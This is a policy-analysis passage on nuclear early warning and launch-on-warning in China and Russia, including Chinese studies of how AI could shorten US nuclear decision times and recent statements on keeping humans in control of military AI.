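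China's government says little about how it would make the decision. According to a report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, summarised by Saalman, nuclear orders would probably go from the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands. That would save time but leave fewer people to question a mistaken order. The report also describes an increasingly capable network of sensors, including over-the-horizon radars, radars for low-flying cruise missiles and early-warning satellites. Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China to build a missile warning system. Satellites matter most for the new posture, because they would detect an American ICBM much earlier than China's ground radars would.

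China's November 2025 white paper on arms control lists early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities the country wants, and repeats its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning is consistent with that promise if the warning is correct, but if China launched after a false alarm, it would unintentionally be the first to use nuclear weapons.

Estimates differ on how long China's nuclear force will remain small. The Pentagon puts it in the low 600s and expects about 1,000 warheads by 2030. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, a US official, told the UN Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that China "may achieve parity within the next four or five years". The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, since 1,000 warheads would be far fewer than the United States already has deployed.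 The Pentagon's forecast is the safer guide to what China can build. A larger force would give China less need to launch quickly.

### Ninety seconds

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut the time for a nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less by building AI and other technologies into its decision systems, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Their study was one of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, military and civilian, that Chris Buckley reviewed in the New York Times on 23 November 2026.

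This is a scenario, and there is no evidence that the United States has or plans such a system. *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, calls it hypothetical. Clubic, a French technology site, notes that the 15 to 30 minutes is the researchers' own baseline. It seems closer to the flight times of submarine missiles and ICBMs than to the time a president has to decide, which is 8 to 13 minutes on Blair's figures.

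Ninety seconds is also hard to reconcile with the American process. Software might eliminate the three minutes of data analysis in Blair's timeline, but eliminating the 13 minutes that people take would mean taking people out of the process. If the 90 seconds started at the first satellite detection, the order would come while an ICBM's engines were still burning and at least seven minutes before any radar could confirm the attack. The United States would then have to give up dual phenomenology as well as human deliberation.

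The estimate makes more sense if the Chinese researchers fear an American first strike. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that China worries about AI letting the United States attack any weapon as soon as it leaves its hiding place or starts to move. If the United States took 15 minutes to decide and a submarine's missile took another 16 to arrive, a truck driving at 60 km an hour could be 31 km from where it was spotted. With a 90-second decision, it could be about 17 km away. The faster decision would cut the search area by about two thirds, but still leave more than 900 square kilometres. Tracking the truck during the missile's flight would help an attacker more than deciding faster, and AI might improve tracking too.

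In this scenario AI causes the shortage of time that Lowther and McGiffin want it to solve. If China believes that the United States can find and strike Chinese missiles within minutes, it has a reason to launch sooner. American planners would then face an adversary with missiles ready to fire on warning, and might ask for faster systems. This could happen even if neither country had built the 90-second system, because each would be reacting to what it fears the other will build.

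Other Chinese work supports the concern, though not the number. 丁 and 江 (2025), two civilian scholars in Shanghai, argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* that American military AI could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They want China to improve its own AI-enabled forces while negotiating rules for them. The Jamestown Foundation reports a prediction from work published in Shanghai in March 2025 that American AI will push China to make its nuclear forces more mobile and better at penetrating defences.

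Chinese experts do not all agree. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report suggesting that better reconnaissance could give distrustful leaders more credible information, and that stronger silos could protect the ability to retaliate. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgement. But according to Clubic, two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and distort decisions along the whole chain of command. Many American critics of the dead hand share that worry.

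Buckley's review shows what Chinese researchers write, which may differ from what Xi Jinping's military advisers believe. Military researchers also have a reason to describe the American threat as large, because doing so supports funding for Chinese forces. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Buckley that such risks weigh heavily in China's strategic thinking. La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the review does not show that AI can already find China's mobile or hidden missiles.

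The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control led to no official talks about AI in nuclear decisions. China's later white paper went back to a looser phrase, human control over "relevant weapon systems", and did not mention nuclear ones. On 19 November 2026, according to Clubic, Trump, Xi and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Taiwanese account says that the three leaders did not discuss AI in nuclear weapons. Bessent and the Taiwanese account may both be right if the agreement was about military decisions in general. In that case, it does not settle whether software may judge an attack warning.

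### Russia's gaps in warning

Russia has as many warheads as the United States, but more of Russia's depend on warning. About half of its deployed long-range warheads are on land-based missiles, compared with about a quarter of American ones. Many of these missiles are carried on trucks, which are hard to find once they disperse, but missiles in silos or on trucks still in their garrisons would be easy targets. Russia's missile submarines mostly stay close to home.

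Russia's warning network also has weak points. The last of its older warning satellites failed around the beginning of 2015, and the first of the new Tundra satellites went up that November. For most of a year Russia relied on radar, which gives about 15 minutes' warning of an ICBM, as American radars did in the early 1960s. Russia had launched six Tundra satellites by the end of 2022, but outside observers doubt that all of them still work. Each one can watch the United States for only part of the day, so losing one or two could leave hours without satellite cover. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia.

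Gaps in Russia's satellite coverage can make false alarms harder to dismiss. In 1983 Soviet commanders could wait for radars to check a mistaken satellite report. Radars can also give false alarms, as one did when Norway launched a research rocket in 1995, and a Russian crew with no satellite overhead would have nothing to check such an alarm against.

Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on arms control with Russia, told ChinaTalk that automating the chain of command offers the United States little. American officers would carry out a president's order, he said, and the country has planned extensively for a decapitation strike, so keeping the decision with the president means only "a very stressful few minutes". He thinks that Russia automated because its leaders do not trust their own people to use the weapons, and that automation might suit Russia better.

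Russia has more to fear from a first strike, but it is harder to support the claim that leaders who distrust their officers will turn to automation. Perimeter appears to have kept officers in charge of the final step, and such leaders may distrust a machine too, especially one that could launch without their permission.

It is more plausible that these countries would be tempted to automate assessment. By the reasoning of Horowitz and colleagues, a country that doubts it could retaliate would set its software to miss fewer attacks and accept more false alarms. Gaps in satellite coverage would make this riskier.

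Better sensors would help Russia more than better software, as satellites helped the United States in the 1970s. Reliable satellites would also give Russian crews a second kind of evidence, which software could not supply without them.
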